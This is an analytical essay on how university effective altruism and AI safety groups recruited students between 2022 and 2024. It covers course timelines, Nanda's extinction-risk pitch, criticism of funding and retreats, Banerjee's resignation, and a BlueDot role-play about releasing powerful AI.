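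CUEA's stated reason was that timelines help determine which technical and governance work is most pressing. This is a good reason to assign a forecast. If transformative AI is likely to come from larger language models within ten years, then research on language models should probably take priority over a mathematical theory of intelligence that could take 30 years to finish. But none of the week's suggested discussion questions was about timing, and the week included no criticism of Cotra's method. In a second, optional article, Karnofsky argued that transformative AI would probably arrive within the lifetimes of today's young people. In the second week, students could also read counter-arguments to AI risk in general, including a collection listed in the syllabus with an estimated reading time of 5 to 300 minutes.

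By October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was recommending AGISF's governance course as well as its alignment course to organisers, for people interested in research or policy work.

CEA's introductory EA programme covered AI in a single unit, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*. A version from late 2023 or after states that transformative AI may well arrive this century. The timeline reading is an article by Max Roser of Our World in Data on what AI experts expect. It appears in the part of the unit that argues for worrying about AI, alongside *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* and *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. CEA thus used a forecast to help persuade participants that the problem was real, whereas CUEA used one to help students choose between kinds of safety work.

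### The case for starting AI safety groups

In 2022 an organiser from Georgia Tech's EA group urged students at other universities to start AI safety groups, citing what existing groups had done that term. Georgia Tech had run AGISF for 33 people between February and April. About 30 of them had no earlier involvement with the EA group, and about 15 now planned to work in AI safety. Oxford's group drew around 70 people to its first talk and had about 60 taking AGISF. At Imperial College London, students gave away more than 100 books and ran a weekly reading group for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students. The organiser knew of 16 groups with significant AI safety activities, compared with more than 80 EA university groups. By November the number of groups with such activities had risen to about 30.

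This is good evidence that students would sign up, but weaker evidence that the groups would produce researchers. The 15 at Georgia Tech had only stated plans, and some may have had similar plans before the course.

Short timelines played little part in the organiser's argument. The organiser wrote that transformative AI might pose a considerable existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future) "within the coming decades or later this century". The organiser saw the problem as urgent because few people were working on it and most students, including most of those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety.

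The organiser also suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity so that the programme would look more mainstream. Georgia Tech's advertising emphasised cutting-edge machine learning research and offered a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. A student could therefore join out of general interest in AI and first encounter a forecast of AGI in the week 1 readings.

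In June 2022 Abby Hoskin, commenting on *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022), observed that many EA organisers, including university groups, were pushing AI risk substantially harder than they had five years earlier. She asked whether people worried about short timelines should instead be moving others out of "meta work", which includes recruiting.

Her question is awkward for student groups because an earlier date for advanced AI gives students more reason to care about AI safety but leaves first-year students less time to become useful. If the date is early enough, it makes more sense to help people who already have the skills.

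### Nanda's argument from a single lifetime

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022) made the best-known attempt to simplify the pitch in *Post 45*, published that February. EA introductions often included longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and sometimes the claim that future people matter as much as those alive now. Nanda, who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, was sceptical of much of this philosophy. He thought it made almost no difference to what he should work on, and that each controversial claim in a pitch risked losing the listener.

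He proposed basing the case on the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought that someone who accepted either claim had enough reason to consider a career working on the problem, and that an introductory fellowship should start with these claims and spend its time on whatever participants found unconvincing.

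On AI, Nanda argued that evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, so engineers could plausibly surpass it. He reasoned that a more capable system that makes plans and understands how power works might have reason to compete with people for control. He put the chance of extinction at perhaps 10–20%, with a lot of uncertainty, but his argument required only a 1% chance.

It also depended on AI arriving in time. Nanda found biological anchors fairly convincing as an upper bound on timelines, and that bound fell "well within my lifetime". He also had an answer for people who thought deep learning was a fad. The field of AI was less than 70 years old, and he thought a dominant approach lasts 10 to 30 years, so someone with 60 years left to live would see two to six more approaches, any of which might work.

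"Upper bound" overstates what Cotra had shown, since she left more than a 20% chance that nobody would be able to afford transformative AI before 2100. But this hardly matters for Nanda's 1%. The chance of catastrophe within a lifetime is roughly the chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, a 1.25% chance that it then causes a catastrophe is enough to reach 1%. If we count only the 50% chance that it arrives by about 2050, 2% is enough, so a reader could think Cotra's dates are decades too early and still accept the pitch.

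Cotra's original median was roughly 2050, and her revised one was roughly 2040. A student aged 20 in 2022 would be 48 in 2050 and 38 in 2040, both well within a normal career. So it was reasonable to tell this student that AI might transform the world while they were still working, and that they should take this into account when deciding what to do.

The same dates give little support for leaving university, and Nanda did not suggest that anyone drop out. If the student has two years of a degree left, finishing it takes up 7% of the time until 2050, or 11% of the time until 2040. Adding a five-year doctorate raises this to 25% or 39%. That is a large share, especially with the earlier date, but the student would finish in 2029 with research training and 11 to 21 years left before the median.

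### Replies to Nanda

Some readers doubted the 1% figure. On LessWrong, where Nanda titled the post *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, one reader suggested that the true chance might be one in a billion if intelligence is hard to scale up and slightly more of it brings little extra power. On the EA Forum, another said they stopped listening to any sentence that began "but if there's even a 1% chance". Nanda thought this went much too far, and was fairly sure that averting a 1% chance of a terrible outcome mattered more than averting a certain outcome a thousand times less bad. Another sceptic turned out to object only to numbers offered without evidence, and called it "totally reasonable" for someone confident that the risk is at least 1% to act on it.

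More of the replies to *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* on the EA Forum accepted the risk but questioned what followed from it. Nanda had said that a 1% chance of extinction, with fewer than 500 people working on the problem, felt "totally sufficient" to him. One commenter answered that people also need a plan to reduce that chance. Researchers disagreed about whether most alignment work was reducing the danger, and many thought careless work could increase it.

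Another commenter argued that individuals should consider the chance that their own work makes the difference, which is far smaller than the chance of catastrophe. Nanda guessed, without claiming much basis for it, that the whole movement could cut the risk by about a tenth. If 10,000 people share equally in a tenth of a 1% risk, each of them reduces the chance of extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is still worth 800 lives on average, many more than most careers save. The argument therefore holds even if each person's contribution is very small, but it depends heavily on the guess of a tenth, and the expected number of lives saved is zero if the work achieves nothing.

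It also isn't obvious that someone who rejects longtermism should make AI their top priority. One commenter supposed that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would cost $100 billion. Counting people alive today and the next six generations, that is about $1,800 per life saved, compared with roughly $4,500 for a good malaria charity. The difference is small for such an uncertain estimate, and if only people alive today count, the cost rises to $12,500, which makes malaria prevention the better choice. Others in the discussion thought the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, which would bring the cost per life below $1,250 and make reducing extinction risk the better choice. Nobody knew the cost to within a factor of ten, so someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably choose either.

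By the end of one long exchange, Nanda conceded that introductory programmes could keep some longtermism, provided they taught it after the material on risk and told participants they could work on AI without accepting it. A newcomer who had just finished the eight-week introductory EA programme gave him some support. They had got stuck on the weeks about longtermism and existential risk, and had begun to question whether they belonged in EA.

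A later critic pointed out that the pitch doesn't justify everything that people worried about AI might want. The critic imagined that the risk was 2% and that a ten-year pause in AI development would halve it. If AI would otherwise have cured most diseases, the critic calculated, the pause would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, to avoid a 1% chance of everyone dying. Nanda agreed that long pauses look much harder to justify without longtermism. He still thought the argument supported safety research, which doesn't require giving up medical progress.

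Two of the replies discussed how to use forecasts in a pitch. One commenter had been trying out an opening that cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, then used biological anchors to argue that AGI was likely within the listener's lifetime. The commenter summarized biological anchors in one line: on current trends, machine learning models would probably become bigger than human brains in that time. This summary is easy to follow, but it omits the hard part of Cotra's report, which is estimating how much training a model of that size would need.

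The other proposal would have made the pitch much more urgent. Forecasters would lead with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the 50% date, and would treat a 10% chance within ten years as "crunch time". Cotra's original forecast already met this standard in 2022, since it gave a 10% chance by 2031. Leading with that date changes the 20-year-old's age from 48 to 29, although the forecast is the same.

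The early date is worth considering because a society that prepares only for the median date has a 50% chance of being unprepared. But students also have to plan for the 90% chance that the early date is too early, in which case they would probably need the training they gave up, and an organiser who quotes only 2031 hides this from them.

### From EA groups to AI safety groups

If students can see the case for working on AI without first accepting EA's moral philosophy, it is less clear why an EA group should make that case. In 2022 some organisers were considering focusing their EA groups entirely on AI safety. The idea drew immediate objections, partly because so few members could expect to find jobs in the field.

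An organiser who had helped set up MAIA gave the fullest argument for the change in *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building, EA's term for recruiting and involving people. MIT students had submitted about five times as many applications to AI safety programmes as to EA ones, with similar levels of outreach for both. The AI programmes also attracted around two dozen students who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience, while very few such students joined the EA ones. The organiser also made an argument like Nanda's, observing that many people who worked full time on AI risk were not doing it mainly out of concern for future generations. Reputation was another reason, since EA had suffered several scandals, including the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, just as the public was becoming more worried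 about AI.

The five-to-one ratio is impressive, but it comes from a university where many students already wanted to study AI. The organiser guessed that the ratios at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge were slightly lower, and also worried that the publicity around AI had made student outreach less necessary than six months earlier.

Jessica McCurdy's companion piece, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS*, collected reasons for organisers who already thought AI safety might be the most important problem to keep an EA group going. The successful AI safety groups were about a year old. They were at top universities and had a great deal of money and unusually talented organisers, so other campuses might not be able to repeat their success. Some good EA organisers also had no particular interest in machine learning, and might bring more people into AI safety by running an excellent EA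 group than a mediocre AI safety one.

CEA's groups team wanted both EA groups and AI safety groups to exist. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) thought talking directly about AI safety was the most straightforward way to get people working on it, but expected EA's broader question of how to do the most good to attract people whom AI safety groups would miss. He wanted EA groups to say early on that many people's best guess was AI safety, while still investigating the question seriously and admitting that the guess might be wrong. Milena Canzler took this to mean that EA groups were funded mainly out of an interest in AI recruitment, and asked why anyone would then keep funding EA in general. Gledhill replied that people with no interest in AI safety could still make the world substantially better, but that groups should spend less time arguing that AI safety isn't a strange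 thing to care about.

In December 2023, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) set out plans for a CEA project to support AI safety groups. The project later moved to another organisation.

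## Criticism of university recruiting, 2022 and 2023

The number of student AI safety groups grew quickly in 2022, when funders in effective altruism (EA) were giving money freely to young people. Some members soon objected to how groups and their funders were attracting students. Most wrote about EA groups, but several thought those groups were in practice recruiting for AI safety.

### Money and oversight

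In April 2022 a writer using the name CitizenTen warned on the EA Forum, in *The Vultures Are Circling*, that easy money would attract people who didn't care about the causes it was meant to fund. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds receiving more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with grants of six or seven figures. CitizenTen didn't object to these grants, and thought funders had good reasons to take risks that ordinary institutions avoid. The problem was that people online were telling each other that they only had to pretend to care about a cause, or "mouth the words community building", to get a grant. CitizenTen had heard of chat servers set up to game the applications.

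This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Good interviewing gives only limited protection. Suppose interviewers accept 60% of sincere applicants and 10% of pretenders. With 95 sincere applicants and 5 pretenders, fewer than one grant in 100 goes to a pretender. If publicity raises the number of pretenders from 5 to 95, the share rises to one in seven, even though the interviewers are as good as before.

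CitizenTen opposed the obvious remedies, arguing that stricter funding would make EA as cautious as everyone else, that tests of commitment to EA would drive away independent thinkers, and that refusing to fund young people would waste talent. The post offered no remedy of its own, though CitizenTen also said the problem had "yet to become an actual problem" and that sincere people still far outnumbered the rest.

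The first reply asked how common this was and what evidence there was. CitizenTen answered that the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and apologised if the post had been too alarmist. Another reader thought the claim was plausible enough to be worth raising. Plausibility seems enough to justify a warning, but the post can't show how many student organisers, if any, were motivated by money.

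Oversight was thin. A CEA staff member, writing in a personal capacity to a former organiser, said that the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff covered about 100 groups, which is 36 minutes per group in a 40-hour week if those staff did nothing else. The former organiser wondered whether having 25 staff would be crazy. The staff member replied that CEA was hiring but didn't want to grow too fast, and that its new University Group Accelerator Program would give people starting a group a mentor and a stipend. The former organiser also asked what would happen to an employee who favoured friends. The staff member said that CEA hid applicants' identities in much of its hiring, but that nobody could remove all bias, especially from referrals, which depend on knowing the person.

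### Counting highly engaged members

Another critic in 2022, a student who had nearly avoided EA, thought that groups were selecting the wrong people even when nobody was after money. EA organisers used the term "highly engaged EA" for, roughly, someone committed enough to plan a career around the movement's ideas. The student argued that groups had come to measure their success by the number of such people, which was another case of Goodhart's law. The people who set the strategy wanted a larger movement that was also thoughtful and good at correcting itself, but by the time the message reached a second-year undergraduate running a group, it was just to make more people enthusiastic.

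The student said this led some organisers to introduce EA by reading from a prepared script, or to record conversations with newcomers in a contacts database without asking them. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. Some people running groups had known about EA for less than ten months.

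One of the student's friends accepted an invitation to criticise the arguments in the first session of an introductory fellowship. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed. Another friend liked the ideas but didn't join because she felt she couldn't be only partly involved. The student had been put off by the offer of a walk with a committee member for career advice, which seemed like trying too hard.

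The student's main argument was that recruiting favoured people who agreed quickly over people who raised objections. An organiser might talk to Alice, who has met plenty of persuasive people with strange ideas and wants her objections answered, and Bob, who hopes somebody will tell him what to do with his life. If the organiser needs more highly engaged members, they will spend the afternoon with Bob. Any one such choice may be reasonable, but if every group makes it, the movement fills up with people like Bob, and some of them go on to recruit the next year's members. The harm is hard to see because people who walk out of an introductory talk rarely explain why. In a survey, EA leaders had ranked the ability to work out what matters most above technical skill in AI among the talents they lacked, and Alice is more likely to have that ability.

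The student conceded that AI safety might be an exception, because one person working on it full time could be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely thought it important. But the best safety researchers accomplish far more than the average one, and in the student's view they all have unusually good judgement. A recruiting method that attracts more people but fewer with good judgement could therefore lose the best researchers, even if AI safety is the only goal.

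An organiser who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 said they heard the word "cult" all the time. At that year's freshers' fair, people at a neighbouring table overheard about ten groups of three use it after leaving the EA stall, out of 2,000 to 3,000 visitors. That is only about 1%, though it leaves out anyone who thought the same and kept quiet. Another reader gave little weight to the opinions of 18-year-olds who had looked at a stall for a few minutes, and pointed out that Alice and Bob were invented. One could equally imagine a sceptic who was drawn to EA and a follower who went to another table. This is a fair criticism of the evidence. Nobody had compared the people who stayed with the people who left, and the student's suggestion of giving dropouts pizza for feedback would have been a cheap way to start.

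### Whether AI safety needs student communities

A third critic that year, also a student organiser, doubted that AI safety needed student communities at all, though the critic did not object to how groups persuaded people. The critic thought it would be hard to sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members could get jobs. Recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a small AI safety laboratory, had drawn about 100 applicants for every technical position, most of them underqualified. The critic proposed that organisers leave their groups and work instead on a recruiting pipeline built specifically to get people into AI safety jobs.

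A reader from Georgia Tech's EA group replied that the two employers attracted so many applicants because their advertisements listed hardly any firm requirements. The reader added that general AI clubs at universities do well even though good AI jobs are scarce, so an AI safety club could too. The critic answered that clubs spend much of their time on things other than training, and that a few central programmes, such as AGISF, could do most of the useful work while taking far less of organisers' time.

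The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If the same 100 people apply for the same ten jobs, every job has 100 applicants, but a tenth of the people get one. Applicants to two laboratories also differ from members of student groups, who might work in policy, in universities or at other companies. But the critic's basic point would still hold at 10%, since the other 90% will have spent their time preparing for a job they don't get. A group that mainly teaches machine learning leaves them with useful skills. *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, written by an organiser a year later, counts this in favour of AI safety groups, whose focus on the subject itself encourages members to build skills.

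The critic didn't discuss timelines, but longer ones strengthen the case for the clubs. With 20 years left, a broad club has time to find and train people who would never have applied to a specialised programme, but five years may be too short.

### The Washington Post at Stanford

These arguments stayed mostly on the EA Forum until July 2023, when the *Washington Post* published a report by Nitasha Tiku, which the Anchorage Daily News ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many led by students whom Open Philanthropy was paying. Its fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and each group could claim up to $100,000 in expenses. She reported that the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars in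 total on a pipeline of people to work on AI risk.

Her main example was Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford AI Alignment in the summer of 2022. He had come to university worried about animal welfare, and when he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's EA group, and AI's progress in 2022 made the warnings seem more credible. He planned to recruit a broad range of students to the new group and "funnel" the most promising ones onward, while avoiding targeted outreach to AI professors who didn't share its concerns. His email advertising the group's seminar promised free bubble tea and mentioned human extinction, but not EA or longtermism. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion programmes by the time of the report. When Tiku told him some people considered the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

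Avoiding sceptical professors probably harmed the students more than the bubble tea did, because those professors were the people on campus best placed to find mistakes in the reading list. Mukobi gave the group's reputation as the reason for avoiding them. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, made a related complaint about the movement's online forums. He found the writing very readable and saw that authors revised their posts in response to comments, but thought this process excluded the academic experts who would normally check such claims.

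Edwards was also one of the few critics who gave a date. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he said no, because there were too many humans in the loop and would be "for 20 or 30 years". Twenty to thirty years from 2023 is the 2040s or early 2050s, roughly the range between Cotra's revised median and her original one. Edwards and Cotra were dating different milestones, and he was more confident than she was that nothing would happen early. Still, a Stanford student could have accepted his dates and seen them as reason enough to take an interest in the field. Edwards himself had come to think there should be room to study AI safety, though he considered climate change the bigger threat.

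Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied for the funder in a comment on a post by Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He accepted that the half-billion figure fairly described the foundation's AI spending over eight years, but said that under 5% of it had gone to student groups, courses and the like. That is less than $25 million. The $80,000 was for someone who took a year off to organise full time in an expensive city, and most organisers received much less. One American group's typical annual budget was about $7,500: roughly $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat.

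Tiku also quoted AI ethicists, including Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, who said that the movement distracted people from present harms such as biased algorithms. Gertler replied that nobody thinks worrying about catastrophic sea level rise distracts from this year's storms, and that both kinds of AI harm arise partly because it is hard to make systems behave as their designers intend. This is a reasonable answer about policy, but it doesn't address the fact that students who spend eight weeks on one kind of harm can't use that time to study the other.

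### Banerjee's resignation

A month later Dave Banerjee, the president of Columbia's EA group, resigned and left the movement. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) begins with how he came to believe in AI safety. He had joined Columbia's introductory fellowship as a first-year student. Within three months organisers had flown him to San Francisco for a conference, where he had about 30 one-to-one conversations, and then for a retreat for people building the longtermist community. At the retreat he felt lost. People kept mentioning ideas he had never heard of, and he nodded and said they made sense. He knew he shouldn't change his mind too much after any one conversation, but nearly everybody told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it.

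After several months and some rereading of EA's critics, he decided that he had been "duped". In the meantime, his new opinion had won him approval. Nobody asked why he prioritised AI safety, but once he had doubts, he found that he was expected to justify them.

Banerjee thought that retreats have this effect because they leave participants no time to check what they hear. For five days, participants hear confident claims on subjects they know little about. They are there to meet people rather than to read counter-arguments in their rooms, so they end up trusting whoever they are talking to. Disagreeing would also draw attention to them in an unfamiliar place. Anyone who looks into the claims afterwards already believes them too strongly.

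He criticized his own conduct as president just as strongly. In the last week of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. He later ran a retreat for newcomers from four universities and felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously.

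His account of the eight-week fellowship is a parody, which he says is exaggerated. The first three weeks introduce the chance to do good, the differences between charities, and empathy for animals. In the fourth week participants learn that the world might end, and in the fifth that future people matter. In the sixth they hear that AI will kill everyone and that they should be working on it. In the seventh they share their own opinions and the facilitator corrects them at length, and in the eighth they are sent to conferences and retreats. People persuaded by weeks four to six stay, while those who preferred the first three weeks may conclude that EA has no place for them. The parody gives no dates, although Columbia's separate AI safety groups had assigned a forecast the year before.

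Banerjee suspected, however, that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, and that the people who became highly engaged mostly had similar views already. In his own cohort, two of the five people favoured AI safety. If the group kept in touch only with those two, all of its continuing members from that cohort would favour AI safety, even though nobody had changed their mind. A group can therefore become uniform through selection alone. Training facilitators to be less persuasive would do little to prevent this, and following up with everyone would do more.

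### Replies from other groups

Many readers of *University EA Groups Need Fixing* recognised the description. One had restarted an EA club at another university and left because members wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. Another had felt like the only person to leave a retreat with such misgivings. But some had seen the opposite. An organiser at the University of Waterloo said that their group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody, and spent its time on projects such as a cheap air purifier. They suggested that "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a more accurate title. Several people remembered experienced members pressing them hard for their reasons, even when they agreed with each other.

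These accounts all come from people who chose to write, and most of the detailed complaints come from selective universities. Banerjee said that he knew Columbia best and had learned about other selective American universities from their organisers. CEA was mentoring 81 groups that autumn, 22 of them in the United States, so his account might be accurate but describe only a minority of groups. It would still matter, because CEA gave its most intensive support to highly ranked universities.

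Others objected to Banerjee's reasoning. One commenter asked whether a student also needs a background in climate science before deciding that climate change is the most important problem. Banerjee had tried to avoid this difficulty by requiring less evidence for mainstream causes, but the commenter thought this only replaced deference to EA with deference to everyone else. Another pointed out that two people out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and that it would be better to see whether they could explain their view in their own words. This is a better test than Banerjee's, and a facilitator can apply it in ten minutes.

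Another objection was that AI safety ought to dominate if the arguments for it are good enough. Critics replied that this missed their complaint, which was that groups told students they would help them find their own answer to how to do the most good, then steered them towards a particular one. This criticism would not apply to a group that called itself an AI safety group from the beginning, even if its reading list was one-sided.

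A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, compared the student retreats with those workshops. CFAR deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people more willing to change their minds. The commenter considered this inherently risky, but said CFAR taught people how to think and did not promote conclusions. Many of its staff were convinced that reducing existential risk was necessary, yet the commenter never heard them discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. The commenter became much less keen to continue with the university programmes as they stood after learning that student retreats were using such an atmosphere to change people's priorities.

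Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of its events. She defended retreats as a rare chance for students to step back from daily life, consider large decisions, and meet people who had acted on theirs. Her own first few retreats were intense and made her feel she didn't belong, but she did not regret them. She thought it important that people have another community to return to that would challenge what they had just heard. That would address part of Banerjee's complaint, but not for a first-year student whose friends are all in the EA group.

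### Paying organisers

Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" and doubted that it had achieved anything. It hadn't made him work longer or take the role more seriously, and he thought most organisers came from wealthy families. He suggested paying only those in need, or reducing the rate to about $15 an hour.

A commenter quoted Open Philanthropy's rates, under which an undergraduate in the United States could receive the equivalent of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. If full time means 2,000 hours a year, that is $22.50 to $40 an hour, or about $10,000 to $18,000 for 15 hours a week over a 30-week academic year. By comparison, one reader's college had paid $9 to $10 an hour for student jobs. The only club leaders it had paid were those of an environmental committee with its own donor.

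Some organisers defended the money. One had always felt guilty about the time organising took, and at least doubled that time after getting funding. McCurdy had held several part-time jobs at university, and said being paid to run her group let her spend those hours on what she considered most important. She gave up the payment in her last semester, when she no longer needed it.

One reader made a version of CitizenTen's argument, that high pay attracts people who want the money, and added that student clubs can't evaluate or dismiss their leaders as a company can. Another worried about sincere organisers. An organiser who believes that funders prefer AI safety has a reason to promote it, and may come to believe in it more firmly because it is uncomfortable to promote something one doubts. Interviewers wouldn't detect this, because the organiser wouldn't be pretending. The organiser who had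 left another club was "quite certain" of getting CEA's money by claiming to prioritise AI safety, but wasn't willing to lie. It is unknown whether the claim would have worked. McCurdy said that CEA most often turned groups down because their organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them, so a false claim alone might not have been enough.

### Whether AI safety should leave EA

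The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote the most prominent reply to Banerjee. He wrote that he had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would have quite different views if he had spent his time among different people. He thought local groups made this worse because they want to succeed, and it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

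MacAskill's best guess at a solution was that AI safety should become a separate movement. Global health and animal welfare had their own movements before EA existed, while much of AI safety had grown up inside EA. If AI safety had its own organisations, people in EA could go back to asking how to do the most good, with AI as one possible answer. He feared that AI safety would otherwise end up "eating EA". He said this even though he was very worried about the next five to ten years of AI and wanted far more resources for safety.

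Some readers disliked the idea. One had come to AI safety through EA's principles and thought it would be wrong to push such people out. Another feared that separate groups would each become more uniform, the problem Banerjee had complained about. That fear is reasonable, because people who disagree about AI are less likely to argue if they no longer attend the same meetings. But separation would at least end the confusion about what a student is joining.

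That September, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) also suggested that the two fields should grow apart. One reader had met somebody at an EA conference in London who had done an AI safety fellowship and still hadn't known that EA conferences covered the subject. Another thought that people struggling to find work might switch to AI because that was where the funding was. The later essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes AI safety as a field with its own momentum and institutions, so the separation that MacAskill wanted did largely happen.

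### What CEA changed

McCurdy replied that CEA had already made some changes to its own stipends, which were separate from Open Philanthropy's larger payments. Organisers now had to ask for a stipend instead of receiving one by default, and CEA held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had met its requirements. CEA was considering dropping stipends altogether. Its interviewers also tested applicants by putting counter-arguments to them.

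By the end of September, Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) had reported in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* that CEA's university groups team had raised its standard for organisers. The team had accepted 111 of 147 applicants to its two mentoring programmes, and had turned down most of the others because they weren't yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated EA ideas. Of those accepted, 36 received a stipend. The team was thinking about basing stipends on need, as Banerjee had suggested, but had not worked out whether that was practical. It had also admitted its first few AI safety groups. Someone on CEA's online courses team had also promised to consider readers' suggestions for the introductory curriculum, such as showing participants survey data on what EA members prioritise, and asking them how similar the movement's priorities would be if it had arisen separately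 in 100 countries.

The critics can't be credited with all of this. The changes to stipends came before Banerjee's post, and Pijpers and colleagues attributed the higher standard to a shortage of funding, not to doubts about how groups had recruited. The money that CitizenTen worried about had become scarcer for other reasons. The team also still judged its work partly by easily counted outcomes, such as whether people had interviewed with or worked for an EA organisation, received career advice, or pledged to donate. It admitted that it couldn't easily tell which of these people would have done the same without its help. The list in the review did not include whether someone had thought hard about which problem to work on, which MacAskill said local groups found difficult to track.

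The online courses team member said that better readings in the curriculum might help, but that the problem probably arose mostly from how people treated one another, which a new reading list wouldn't change.

### How a near date affects deliberation

Few of these critics disputed a forecast. CitizenTen worried about money, the student who described Alice and Bob worried about recruiting methods, and Banerjee worried about both. Banerjee allowed that AI safety might be the most important problem of the time. Besides Edwards, the clearest exception was a commenter on Banerjee's post who was worried about AI but thought EA members accepted certain ideas far too easily, including that AGI would probably arrive within a decade. Another commenter mostly agreed but was "only" 95% confident that human-like agents would not exist by 2032, which left a 5% chance that they would. By comparison, Toby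 Ord in 2026 gave a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

Forecasts still affect recruiting methods, because a nearer date makes hesitation seem more harmful. In his reply to Banerjee, MacAskill wrote that to somebody who thinks the end of the world is imminent, a person who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful". An organiser who believes this has a motive to cut the discussion short, and it is just as strong if the forecast is correct.

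A rough calculation shows how much deliberation a near date rules out. Suppose a student has been persuaded to work on AI safety, and three months of checking would reveal whether that was a mistake. If there are 25 years left for the work to matter, checking takes 1% of that time, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1%. If only three years are left, checking takes about 8% of the time, and the chance of a mistake has to be above 8%. Checking is never perfectly reliable, and if it would catch only half of all mistakes, the thresholds double to 2% and 17%.

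So a near date justifies a quicker decision, but not the kind Banerjee made at his retreat. After five days of hearing one side of an argument on a subject they hadn't studied, someone has well over a 17% chance of having missed something that matters to their choice of career. The student can also shorten the check to two weeks of reading the best objections, which takes about 1.3% of three years and could easily fit between a retreat and a workshop application. In any case, the forecast on most of these groups' reading lists in 2022 left decades rather than three years.

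If ten students hurry into the field and one becomes a good researcher, the organiser can report a success, but most of the harm from choosing badly falls on the other nine. This is a reason for someone other than the recruiter to tell students how long they can safely take to decide.

Urgency can also leave careful students with less to read. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, says someone expecting AGI within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing". Researchers who don't write papers for this reason leave more of the argument in forum posts and private conversations, where outsiders like Edwards are less likely to examine it.

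## BlueDot's 2024 course and Situational Awareness

BlueDot Impact ran its alignment course in early 2023 and did not run it again until March 2024. In the 2023 round, participants spent the first week on whether and when AGI could arrive, and the main readings included Scott Alexander's essay on biological anchors. In 2024, BlueDot called the first session "AI and the Years Ahead", and participants spent most of it imagining a world that already had powerful AI.

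That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He based this on the growth of computing power and better algorithms, much as Cotra had, but his date was more than twenty years earlier than her original median. BlueDot later assigned two of his chapters, though in a course on economics.

### A role-play about tomorrow

BlueDot Impact's plan for facilitators introduced the session with the claim that AI had been advancing "with no sign of slowing down" and that this could lead to transformative AI in participants' lifetimes. It gave no date or probability.

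The language became more urgent in the first long exercise, where participants read in the prompt that AI might "soon" be able to do most economically productive work. To prepare, they had written about how AI would affect their own jobs and researched a case in which complicated software had failed. They then considered what their case implied for a world in which AI did most jobs or governments relied on it for most decisions.

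The role-play took up the last 45 minutes before the wrap-up. In the scenario, a secretive company called Agentia AI has built a system that can do many remote jobs, and could run millions of copies for a fraction of what human workers cost. In the company's tests, the system usually, but not always, did what people wanted. Agentia will release it in 24 hours, and only the company and the cohort know. Participants had eight minutes to write down ideas and twelve to agree on a plan.

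The facilitator then shared breaking news. World leaders had taken the cohort's warning seriously but couldn't act in time. A couple of hours after the release, North Korea announced that it had stolen the model and threatened to do serious harm with it unless the United States helped it expand its nuclear weapons programme. The leaders wanted to know what to do next, and participants had another 17 minutes to answer.

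This exercise is a good way for participants to find out how unprepared they are, but it isn't evidence about when such a system will exist. A participant could find every step of the story believable and still think the system is fifty years away. After 45 minutes of treating the release as imminent, it is easy to confuse the question of how unprepared one is with the question of how soon the system will arrive.

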